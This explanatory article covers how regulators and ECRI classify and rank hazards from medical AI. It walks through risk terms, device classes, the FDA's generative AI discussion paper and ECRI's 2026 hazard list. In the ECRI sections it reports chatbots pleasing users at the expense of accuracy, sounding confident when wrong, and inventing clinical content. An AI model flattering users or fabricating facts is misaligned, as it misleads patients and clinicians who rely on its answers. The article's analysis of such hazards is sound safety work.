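# How health care safety organizations classify and rank AI hazards

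## Health care's safety bodies and the terms they use

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning to do part of the work of care. Its makers derive its behavior from data instead of writing it out as rules. It marks a suspected tumor on a scan, estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack, or writes up a consultation. Its failures can harm patients, and several kinds of organization try to track them. Regulators sort products by risk before sale and collect reports of problems afterwards. Safety nonprofits publish rankings of hazards, and hospitals log what goes wrong on their own wards. Most of these methods are older than medical AI and were developed for pumps, implants and X-ray machines. Health care has decades of practice at deciding which failures deserve attention first, a problem that anyone setting priorities for AI safety in general also faces.

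### Hazard, harm and risk

One example is the home blood glucose meter. A person with diabetes puts a drop of blood on a test strip, reads a number in an app, and uses it to decide how much insulin to inject. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists one such meter among the AI devices with the most reports to the US regulator, mainly about incorrect readings.

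A **hazard** is a possible source of harm. Here it is the meter's potential to show a number well above the true one, which exists even if a particular owner never sees a bad reading. **Harm** is the injury itself, as when the user trusts a falsely high number, injects too much insulin and passes out. **Risk** combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A meter that is always off by two percent has a hazard but hardly any risk, because nobody would change a dose over so small an error.

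An **adverse event** is an event that has happened in which a patient or user was harmed, or could have been, and to which a device or care process may have contributed. The user who passed out had an adverse event. If another user sees the same absurdly high number but feels fine, tests again with a fresh strip and injects nothing, that is a **near miss**, an error that hurt no one because someone caught it in time or by luck. Under this broad definition, a near miss is also an adverse event, but many hospitals use the term only for cases of actual injury, so two organizations' totals may not cover the same kinds of events.

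US law leans toward the wide reading. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. So a false reading can require a medical device report even if the user caught it in time. These reports go into a public database called MAUDE. A reportable event can also involve user error. If the owner had left the strips in a damp bathroom, safety staff would call this a use problem, meaning a failure in how people operate or rely on a device.

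### How makers manage risk

The international standard for this work is ISO 14971. A maker who follows it starts from the product's intended use and the misuse that one could reasonably foresee, lists the hazards, and traces the chain of events by which each could reach a patient. Then comes an estimate of severity and probability for each harm. It often helps to split the probability in two:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2$$

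where $P_1$ is the chance that a dangerous situation arises and $P_2$ the chance that the situation, once there, leads to harm. To put invented numbers on the meter, suppose that one test in 10,000 gives a dangerously high reading and that one such reading in 50 ends with an unconscious user. The probability of harm is then one in 500,000 per test. That sounds small, but 100,000 owners who test four times a day run 146 million tests a year, and about 290 of them would pass out.

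The maker next decides whether the risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 sets no universal threshold, so each maker writes its own criteria within what the law allows. If the risk is too high, the maker must reduce it, first through a safer design (a strip whose chemistry tolerates damp), then through protective measures (a meter that rejects a spoiled strip), and only then through a warning in the leaflet. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, asks for the same order in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), its guidance on AI note-writing tools, and calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction". The maker then checks that the remedies have not created new hazards, judges the risk that remains, and monitors the product once it is on sale so that it can use real complaints to correct its first estimates.

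For AI, the weak point of this sequence is probably the estimate of probability. $P_1$ depends on which patients the software is used on, and $P_2$ depends on whether a busy clinician notices the mistake. Both can vary between hospitals, and neither is easy to measure before the software is sold.

### Who does what

The FDA decides which devices may go on sale in the United States, receives reports about them and oversees recalls, in which a maker corrects or removes a product. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the United Kingdom. The European Union has no single device regulator. National authorities police the market, and independent certifiers called notified bodies check devices above the lowest risk class before sale. Great Britain has its own certifiers, called approved bodies. When a maker has to fix a device already in use, European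 users usually learn of it from a field safety notice.

Regulators coordinate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which publishes guidance and maintains shared codes for describing device failures but cannot enforce either. According to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026), the forum's AI group includes regulators from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK and the US, and two industry associations.

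Outside government, ECRI, a US nonprofit that tests medical equipment and investigates accidents, publishes a yearly ranking of technology hazards. US hospitals can report events in confidence to patient safety organizations, with legal protection against the use of those reports in court. Accreditors, the largest of which in the US is the Joint Commission, inspect hospitals against standards of care and can press them to adopt safety practices that device regulators cannot order. Hospitals choose and install the software and are the first to see its errors. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic centers examine their AI tools closely, but that it remains unclear who must make sure the tools keep performing well over the years. Owens thinks vendors should do this but finds that they do not always do so.

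### Which AI products count as devices

All of these regulators have power over a product only if it is a medical device, which depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker states for it. In the US, AI is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) summarizes the statute. The FDA typically does not regulate scheduling and billing software.

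Under the MHRA's guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device can depend on how its maker describes it. The guidance gives the example of an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts a summary for the clinician to check. The scribe is not a device if it is sold as a help with paperwork, but an identical scribe is a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". If the sales material promotes a feature that suggests diagnoses, the product is still a device even with a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis.

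In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the US definition. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer or display of certain data, and some decision support for clinicians. This last exclusion is the hardest to apply. As the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a tool has to pass four tests to qualify:

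- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA also declines to enforce the rules against some tools that fail its criteria. One example is a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would stay under oversight, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to question it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that developers can't tell from this which time frames would avoid oversight.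 They also note that the FDA treated such risk scores as devices outright in 2022, and they worry that scores without proper validation could now reach clinicians.

The FDA loosened its policy on wellness products at the same time. A wristband that estimates blood pressure with a light sensor can now avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, its maker sells it only for wellness and not to guide treatment. Not long before, the agency had sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about a similar blood pressure feature.

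The FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients, rather than professionals, to be a medical device. But MedTech Dive reports that general commercial chatbots, which their makers offer as tools for any purpose, are currently outside the agency's purview. People still use them for health. In one survey the outlet cites, nearly a quarter of those who use large language models, the technology behind these chatbots, had used one for mental health.

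Device law requires makers to report adverse events only for products that qualify as medical devices. The maker of a chatbot or a plain scribe has no such duty, so regulators may have no record of an error in one of these products, which matters for any count of AI failures. Companies know where the boundary is, and Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

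### How many AI devices there are

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). In June, the Congressional Research Service had put the number at about 1,450. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries, or 76 percent, and cardiology is second with 154. The true number of devices is likely higher, since the FDA compiles the list from public information and does not claim that it is complete. The list also doesn't show how often each device is used. Safety analysts call that missing figure the denominator, and without it they cannot calculate a failure rate from a count of reports.

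As of September, none of the listed devices used generative AI, the kind that composes text or images. The FDA has granted several such products breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up development and review. One of them, from RecovryAI, interacts directly with patients. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess generative devices and asked for comments by October 19.

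### The failures that recur

**Wrong output** is the simplest failure, in which the software runs as designed but gives an incorrect answer. A tool that looks for disease can raise a false alarm or miss a real case, and its makers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Babic and colleagues describe a laboratory system that identifies microbes by comparing test results with a library of known profiles. It sometimes names the wrong organism, often apparently because the library has gaps. Depending on what happens next, such a mistake can threaten a patient's life or cause no harm, and the reports seldom show which happened.

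**Poor performance on under-represented patients** arises when the people in the training data differ from the people in the clinic. An average can hide it. If a device is right for 95 percent of 900 patients from a well-represented group and 70 percent of 100 patients from a smaller one, its overall accuracy is 92.5 percent, even though it fails three in ten of the smaller group. Published research is often not enough to tell whether a real device has this problem. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and found that studies tended to have small, homogeneous groups of patients and frequently excluded vulnerable people.

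**Decline as conditions change** can happen even if nobody touches the software. Statisticians distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a hospital opens a geriatric ward and uses a model trained mostly on younger adults. In concept drift, the link between patients' features and the outcome changes, as when a new treatment makes a once-deadly pattern of symptoms survivable but an old risk score still predicts death. In both cases the device still runs but is wrong a little more often each month, and Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's category of "malfunction" fits such problems badly.

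**Invented content**, which engineers call hallucination or confabulation, is a hazard of generative AI in particular. The software composes a plausible statement with no basis in its input. A scribe might add to the record an allergy that the patient never mentioned, and the next doctor to read it would have no reason to doubt it. The MHRA treats hallucination as a known hazard that makers of generative products should reduce by design before resorting to warnings. The false passages are hard to catch because they may look authentic to users, a danger that the FDA also raised in its August paper, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

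**Over-reliance by users** turns any of these errors into harm. The FDA calls people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, where a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. A radiologist who stops searching a scan because the software flagged nothing makes an error of omission, and the software may not have been designed to detect what was missed. The bias grows when a decision is urgent, which is why the FDA will not exempt decision support for critical, time-sensitive tasks from device law. It also weakens a safeguard for exempt products such as plain scribes, which stay outside device law partly because clinicians are expected to read and correct the drafts.

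## Sorting AI devices by risk before they are sold

A new device has no failure record, so regulators classify it by how badly it could harm a patient if it went wrong. The class determines how much evidence the maker must provide before selling the device, and it depends mostly on the intended use. A maker who claims more for a product, or intends it for sicker patients, must provide more evidence.

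### The IMDRF grid

Many of the schemes for software derive from a grid that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published in 2014. Its rows describe the patient's condition. A condition is critical if timely, correct diagnosis or treatment is vital to prevent death or permanent disability. It is serious if a mistake could lead to an unnecessary biopsy or lasting damage, but a short delay would not normally cause death. Slower, milder conditions are non-serious.

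The columns show how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. Software that treats or diagnoses gives an answer that someone acts on immediately. Software that drives care guides the next step, for instance by moving a patient up the queue. Software that informs care adds to what the clinician already knows. The categories run from I, the lowest impact, to IV, the highest.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
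|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A stroke triage tool analyzes brain scans as soon as they are taken and alerts a specialist if it detects a likely blocked artery. The tool drives care because its alert changes which scan the specialist opens first, although the specialist still makes the diagnosis. Since stroke is a critical condition, a tool that drives its care belongs in category III.

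A skin-lesion app that assesses whether a mole in a user's photo looks like cancer provides a diagnosis. If only doctors used the app, the condition could be classed as serious, which would put the app in category III. But IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support, so the consumer version falls in category IV.

A symptom chatbot is harder to place because its category depends on what its maker says it is for. Two chatbots could run on the same model and give the same replies but belong in different categories. If the maker offers the chatbot as a guide to colds and rashes, it informs care for non-serious conditions and falls in category I. If the maker says it can advise people whether to go to the emergency room, it is doing triage, and some of those people will be having heart attacks. It then falls in category III, since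 IMDRF gives a product with several uses the highest category that its stated purpose reaches.

### Classes in the United States and Europe

The FDA's three classes predate medical AI by decades. Class I covers simple things such as bandages, which need only meet general rules. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as prescribed performance tests, and most need a 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Class III is for devices such as pacemakers, whose makers must prove safety and effectiveness without relying on equivalence to an earlier device. A new kind of device starts in Class III by default, but its maker can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class. Viz.AI did so with its stroke triage tool, which the FDA put in Class II in 2018, and makers of later stroke tools could then claim equivalence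 to it.

More than 96 percent of AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to an American Hospital Association figure reported by 24x7. So the US class does little to rank AI devices against each other. For example, a stroke alarm and a program that measures heart chamber size can both be Class II.

The European Union sorts devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) and has a rule specifically for software. EU guidance links that rule to the IMDRF grid, so that category IV becomes class III, category III becomes IIb, and the remaining cells become IIa. By this reading, the stroke tool is IIb and the consumer skin app is III. The chatbot is IIb if it does triage and IIa if it only informs medical decisions. Little software that bears on diagnosis or treatment still falls in class I.

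The EU's AI Act builds on these classes. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk under the Act if device law already requires a notified body to check it, which in practice means class IIa and above. Its maker then has further duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A device placed in too low a class can therefore escape these duties as well. The duties were due to start in August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them until August 2028. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would apply the high-risk duties to device makers only through device law.

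Some decision-support software has no US class because it falls outside the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must pass four FDA tests, and none of the three example products could pass them all. The stroke tool and the skin app analyze images, and the chatbot advises patients instead of professionals. A chatbot for doctors that showed its reasoning and sources might pass. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA also relaxed its position on tools that offer a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now declines to enforce device rules against such a tool if only one option makes clinical sense and the tool passes the other tests.

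### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, dated August 18, 2026, sets out a new grid for generative products. The paper is not binding. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether existing law would allow what it discusses.

The FDA issued a separate paper because generative products do not fit the usual way of testing software. To test a tumor detector, a maker can collect a representative set of scans with known answers and count the errors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists why this is difficult for generative AI. Users can type anything, the outputs vary, and one product may do several jobs. A new model, a reworded prompt or an altered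 guardrail can also change the product. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's warning that methods made for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit such devices.

One axis of the grid measures how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a score for future heart risk, without pointing to any action. At the next level, it gives information that directs an action, such as advice to go to the emergency room. Above that, it takes actions itself, under a clinician's supervision at one level and alone at the highest. The other axis measures how much harm would result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

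*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, relays examples from the FDA's paper. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to seek emergency care and advising a change of insulin dose rank high, although in both cases the software only produces text. Among fully autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke.

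Several refinements concern what the software does in practice, whatever its label claims. The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and a maker cannot lower it by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that plainly directs an action. Conversations can also drift, as when a person asks what causes headaches, mentions a stiff neck ten messages later, and is eventually told to take painkillers and sleep. The agency would therefore assess realistic conversations from start to finish. It would also count both too little and too much caution as errors, since sending everyone to the emergency room does harm too.

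The FDA is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. It raises a similar concern about general doctors who use a tool built for specialists. Arnold & Porter notes the resemblance to the decision-support exclusion, which also depends on whether the user can judge the basis of a recommendation. But the two schemes don't match exactly, and the paper doesn't change the decision-support policy.

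A product's place on the grid would influence how much testing its maker has to do. The FDA bases this approach on the licensing of doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet. The maker would first test the product on benchmarks chosen from ten areas to fit its use. These areas include whether the product recognizes an emergency, calculates doses correctly for patients with weak kidneys, admits uncertainty, and works as well for people who speak a dialect. The maker would then test it in more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a live clinic but staff never see its output. A full clinical trial would not always be necessary. In every case the maker would have to test the finished product, since good results for the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which a product is built) would not be enough.

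Another law firm's note, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions are devices, what evidence a product in each region of the grid would need, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. A maker can therefore place a product on both axes and still not know what to submit.

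At least one product with a language model may already have come through the old system. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc through a 510(k) in December 2025, but MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two may be using different definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as using a language model for the conversation with a fixed protocol underneath.

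### Less proof before sale, more checks after

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitors it closely once it is on sale. The maker might rerun the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks how makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies should divide this work.

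Innolitics argues strongly for trading studies before sale for monitoring afterward. A study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells this kind of engineering work, so it has a financial interest in the argument, but its criticism of studies before sale is sound.

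Monitoring after launch can also miss rare failures if too few conversations are checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot wrongly reassures one in 2,000 people who describe a heart attack. A premarket test with 500 such conversations has a 78 percent chance of showing no failures. After launch, 100,000 such conversations would contain about 50 failures, but clinicians who review a random one percent of them still have a 61 percent chance of seeing none. To find failures more reliably, they would have to read far more conversations or pick out the dangerous ones, which is presumably why the FDA asks whether other software could do some of the monitoring. In the meantime, the patients in those 50 conversations bear the consequences of the uncertainty that the agency accepted.

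Another difficulty is that many generative devices will rely on a foundation model from another company, which can change the model without asking the device maker. The FDA suggests that makers could retest after a change against the same benchmarks as before. For changes that a maker can foresee, it mentions predetermined change control plans, in which the agency agrees to certain updates in advance. It also raises the idea of a confidential file in which model developers could describe their training data and known failures, and promise notice of updates. The file would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose.

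### The autumn comments

The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, care providers and device companies.

Businesses broadly liked the two axes but did not want them to determine much automatically. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to use the grid to guide risk management and evidence, and warns against a "de facto new classification system". It also objects that the line between informing and directing is so vague that companies could describe near-identical products differently and reviewers could disagree about both products. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples.

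The Chamber also makes a good point about sharp boundaries. If a small change of wording moves a product into a much stricter category, makers will design the product to avoid that category instead of reducing the risk. Makers of AI scribes already face such a boundary between products that device law covers and those it doesn't. The Chamber is less convincing when it opposes any presumption that tools for patients are riskier. It's right that a tool that collects questions for the next appointment is safer than one that recommends a new dose tonight. But when the output and urgency are the same, a patient at home is less likely than a nurse to catch an error. A presumption that makers can rebut with evidence seems a reasonable way to reflect that difference.

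Hospitals and doctors were more concerned with who should be held accountable for failures. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is true of the model, but a hospital knows more about its own patients and how staff use the product. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, favors risk-based oversight that leaves room for responsible innovation. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to the title Targeted News Service gives its letter.

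Patients' wishes are clearest from an earlier round, when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive found that patients called for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, and device companies preferred the existing rules. The agency now plans to turn some of this into policy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Covington had warned that formal policy could take months to years, because the main guidance documents came years after a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019.

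### What a class leaves out

Both grids leave out how often the software is wrong. In the terms of ISO 14971, the row for the patient's condition and the FDA's axis of consequences represent severity. The other axis, which measures either the weight of the output or the independence of the software, roughly approximates $P_2$, the chance that a dangerous situation ends in harm, because people have fewer opportunities to step in as either increases. Neither grid includes $P_1$, the chance that the dangerous situation arises. Two stroke tools would therefore occupy the same cell even if one missed 5 blocked arteries in 100 and the other missed 25. This makes a class useful to a regulator deciding how much evidence to ask for, but not to a hospital deciding which of two products to worry about.

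Clinician supervision is an unreliable stand-in for $P_2$, because automation bias can make it ineffective while the product still ranks as supervised. A device's risk class also does not show whether its model fails at random, mostly on one group of patients, or more often over time, and each of these needs a different remedy.

The grids account even less for off-label use, meaning use for a purpose or patient group that the maker did not claim. US doctors may generally use a device this way, although its maker may not promote such use. If a hospital used a stroke tool validated on adults to read teenagers' scans, the tool's class would stay the same even if its error rate doubled. ISO 14971 fills part of this gap by requiring makers to consider foreseeable misuse, and the FDA's plan to judge whole conversations would fill a little more. But both apply only once a product counts as a device,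 so neither covers general chatbots.

Regulators still have reasons to start from intended use. It is one of the few things they can know for certain about a product before it is sold. It also defines what the evidence must show, since nobody can show that a scalpel or a language model is safe in general, only that it is safe enough for a stated task. Because the maker writes the claim, a regulator can hold the maker to it and can act if the advertising goes further. Review also takes time and money, so the FDA wants the amount of testing for a device to be "proportionate to its risk". An agency that required the same trial for software that gives advice on poison ivy as for software that orders stroke drugs would spend much of its effort on low-risk products.

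## ECRI's annual list of health technology hazards

ECRI, a private nonprofit, has published a yearly list of ten health technology hazards since 2008. It wants hospitals, manufacturers and others to work on these hazards, but can't order them to act. ECRI can rank any technology, including general chatbots, which have no risk class even if many people ask them medical questions. For 2026, it ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first.

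ECRI defines a hazard broadly. The definition in its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), the free summary of its latest report, covers device faults, design features and any "method of use" that might put patients or users at risk. A chatbot that works exactly as its maker intended can therefore still create a hazard if people rely on it for the wrong things.

Each entry must also be a **generic hazard**, a problem that comes with using a type of technology, or a combination of types, rather than a defect in one model or one supplier's product. For example, a particular glucose sensor that reads too high is a specific problem, which ECRI handles in an alert. Its summary cites more than 20 such alerts about home diabetes equipment over three years. The generic hazard, fourth on the 2026 list, is that warnings like these often fail to reach the people who wear the devices. Likewise,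 ECRI names ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok as examples of AI chatbots but doesn't tell hospitals whether one is safer than another.

### From nominations to a final ten

ECRI's engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts first nominate topics. They draw on accident investigations, tests in ECRI's laboratory, hospital visits, published research, and conversations with people who buy, maintain, use and sell the equipment. They also consider thousands of problem reports. Some come from hospitals that share data with ECRI's patient safety organization, and others through its Problem Reporting Network, which ECRI expanded in August to capture AI errors specifically (ECRI, 2026).

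Next, professionals from across ECRI and its affiliates and outside advisers review the nominations and select their top ten. ECRI treats these selections as feedback and weighs six criteria to decide the final list. Its summary doesn't include the number of nominations, the advisers' names or the method for reconciling different choices.

Before publishing its 2022 list, ECRI (2021) presented the topics to its members in a webcast and asked which ones belonged at the top. This suggests that ECRI had chosen the topics but not yet decided their order.

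### Six criteria and one requirement

The criteria are questions, and ECRI's staff and advisers answer them by judgment:

- **Severity:** How likely is the hazard to cause serious injury or death?
- **Frequency:** How likely is the hazard to occur, and does it occur often?
- **Breadth:** Do many facilities face it, or could one occurrence affect a great number of people?
- **Insidiousness:** Is it hard to recognize, or could it set off a chain of further errors before anyone corrects it?
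- **Public profile:** Is it likely to attract publicity, damage a hospital's reputation, or draw the attention of regulators and accreditors?
- **Preventability:** Can people take practical steps now to prevent it or reduce the risk, and would greater awareness help?

Severity and frequency together come close to risk as ISO 14971 defines it. Breadth and insidiousness cover factors that a probability per use would leave out. For example, a hospital-wide computer failure may be rare, but it affects every patient in the building at once.

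Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, so a deadly problem that nobody yet knows how to reduce can't qualify. Any one of the other five criteria can then justify including a hazard. For example, a fault that has never hurt anyone can qualify because it is hard to notice, and a problem that has mainly attracted headlines can qualify because of that publicity.

Requiring hazards to be preventable makes sense for a list meant to direct effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hazard injures 100 patients a year and hospitals could prevent 5 percent of those injuries, while another injures 20 and hospitals could prevent 80 percent. Addressing the first would prevent 5 injuries a year, and addressing the second would prevent 16. ECRI's rule is cruder than this calculation because a hazard meets it if it is preventable at all. The rule determines only which hazards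 can make the list, and ECRI publishes no weights that would explain why one ranks above another.

### AI's rise from eighth place to first

AI first appeared on the list well before chatbots became popular. The rankings below come from a timeline in ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub*. The timeline has no AI entry for 2023.

| List | Place | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | AI for diagnostic imaging may misrepresent certain patient populations |
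| 2022 | 7 | AI-based reconstruction can distort images |
| 2024 | 5 | Insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies |
| 2025 | 1 | Risks with AI-enabled health technologies |
| 2026 | 1 | Misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare |

The first two entries described technical faults in medical imaging. The 2021 entry covered the risk that software would give misleading results for patients from under-represented groups. The 2022 entry covered image reconstruction, in which software turns a scanner's raw data into a picture. The algorithm can introduce distortions that hide a real finding or look like one, and the radiologist may not notice.

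By 2024 ECRI was more concerned with hospitals, which were adopting AI faster than they were setting up committees and policies to oversee it. The 2025 entry covered almost all AI used in health care. ECRI's *Managing the Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Health Technologies* attributes the risks to biased training data, models that don't suit the patients they serve, and hospitals that never check performance after installation. ECRI also cited organizational failures, such as unrealistic expectations and undefined goals. ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* also warns that AI in ancillary systems that aren't regulated as medical devices can profoundly affect care.

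A topic's rank on ECRI's list depends partly on how broadly ECRI defines it. AI rose from fifth place to first on the 2025 list, which Wicklund (2024), writing for HealthLeaders, reasonably took as a sign of growing concern. The rise doesn't show that AI was hurting more patients, because the entry had also become much broader. "Risks with AI-enabled health technologies" covered everything from diagnosis to appointment scheduling, while the sixth entry, dangerously low default alarm limits on anesthesia units, concerned one setting on one kind of machine. If ECRI had split the AI entry into biased imaging tools, invented text in patient records and models whose performance declines unnoticed, each part might have ranked lower.

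### From medical devices to general products

The 2026 entry is narrower than the one before it, but further removed from the devices ECRI has traditionally tested. Rob Schluth, who leads work on the list, said in a webinar that the top hazard isn't even a medical device, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety, adds that ECRI deliberately tested only widely available chatbots and left out products built for health, such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that draws on medical journals.

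In *Chatbots rank as most dangerous healthcare hazard* (Southwick, 2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, explained why chatbots topped the list. He said nobody designed general chatbots for medicine, so they lack specific medical safeguards and did not have to meet medical design requirements. People have also grown so used to them for everyday tasks that their use has gradually spread to clinical work. Schabacker doesn't want to "demonize" them and expects them to become very useful in medicine.

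The word "misuse" implies that the hazard comes from how people use chatbots, and much of ECRI's advice is accordingly for users and hospitals. But tens of millions of people ask a chatbot about their health every day, so its maker almost certainly foresees this use. A medical device maker would have to plan for it, but with a general chatbot, the people asking the questions are left to prevent the harm.

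### The 2026 list

ECRI released the list in January 2026, in this order:

1. Misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare
2. Hospitals unprepared for "digital darkness", when computer systems and patient records suddenly become unavailable
3. Medical products that are substandard or falsified
4. Recall notices that fail to reach people who manage diabetes at home
5. Tubes or syringes connected to the wrong patient line
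6. Too little use of medication safety technologies around surgery
7. Deficient cleaning instructions for devices
8. Older medical devices that are open to cyberattack
9. Technology designed or set up in ways that push staff into unsafe routines
10. Impure water in the sterilization of instruments

Only the first entry is specifically about AI, although some of the others also apply to it. The ninth, for instance, concerns software whose default settings don't suit a hospital's patients. Much of the rest covers ordinary hazards that don't involve AI, such as dirty instruments and impure water, which can infect patients. ECRI ranks these with AI because the same managers have to divide their time and money among all of them.

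ECRI states that most of the hazards it drops from the list persist. ECRI's *Challenges with home-use medical devices for patients and caregivers* (2024) records deficient cleaning instructions as the second hazard for 2024. They missed the 2025 list, then returned at seventh. Year-to-year changes in the list are therefore poor evidence of whether a problem is growing or shrinking.

The 2027 list did not appear to be out by early December 2026. ECRI's AI page still presented the 2026 edition as the latest in mid-November. The 2025 list came out in early December 2024, but the 2026 list did not come out until January 2026.

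### Why chatbots came first

ECRI's main concern is that chatbots, which produce text by predicting what words come next, can sound just as authoritative when they are wrong as when they are right. ECRI also points to biases in the training data and to the models' tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Schabacker told Southwick that chatbots don't hedge or admit when the evidence is thin. That claim is too broad, since chatbots often do add such cautions, but these don't help someone who gets a confident error without one.

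Chatbots can also give dangerous answers when a purchasing manager asks which gloves to buy or a nurse asks how to set up a machine, though neither may think of this as seeking medical advice. In ECRI's tests, chatbots sometimes recommended products, or ways of using them, that could harm patients or staff.

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites an OpenAI analysis that found more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information. According to OpenAI figures reported by Healthcare Dive, more than 5 percent of all messages to ChatGPT are about healthcare, and a quarter of its 800 million regular users ask a healthcare question every week. ECRI expects reliance on chatbots to grow as care becomes more expensive and hospitals and clinics close.

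These numbers show how many people ask, but not how many get a harmful answer and act on it. If one in 100,000 of the 40 million people came to harm, there would be 400 cases a day, and if it were one in 10 million, there would be 4. ECRI has a rough figure for the number of users but no count of failures, the reverse of what safety analysts usually have when they study device reports.

### What ECRI's chatbot tests found

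ECRI's most detailed example involves electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with a high-frequency electric current. The current enters the body at the tip of the instrument and leaves through a large adhesive pad on the skin, called the return electrode. The pad needs good contact over a wide area to spread the current. Over a bony spot the contact is less even, so the current can concentrate in a small patch of skin and burn it.

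ECRI asked a chatbot whether it was acceptable to place an electrosurgical return electrode over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said it was, which is wrong and could burn the patient. ECRI had already ranked burns from one type of electrosurgical electrode seventh on its 2024 list.

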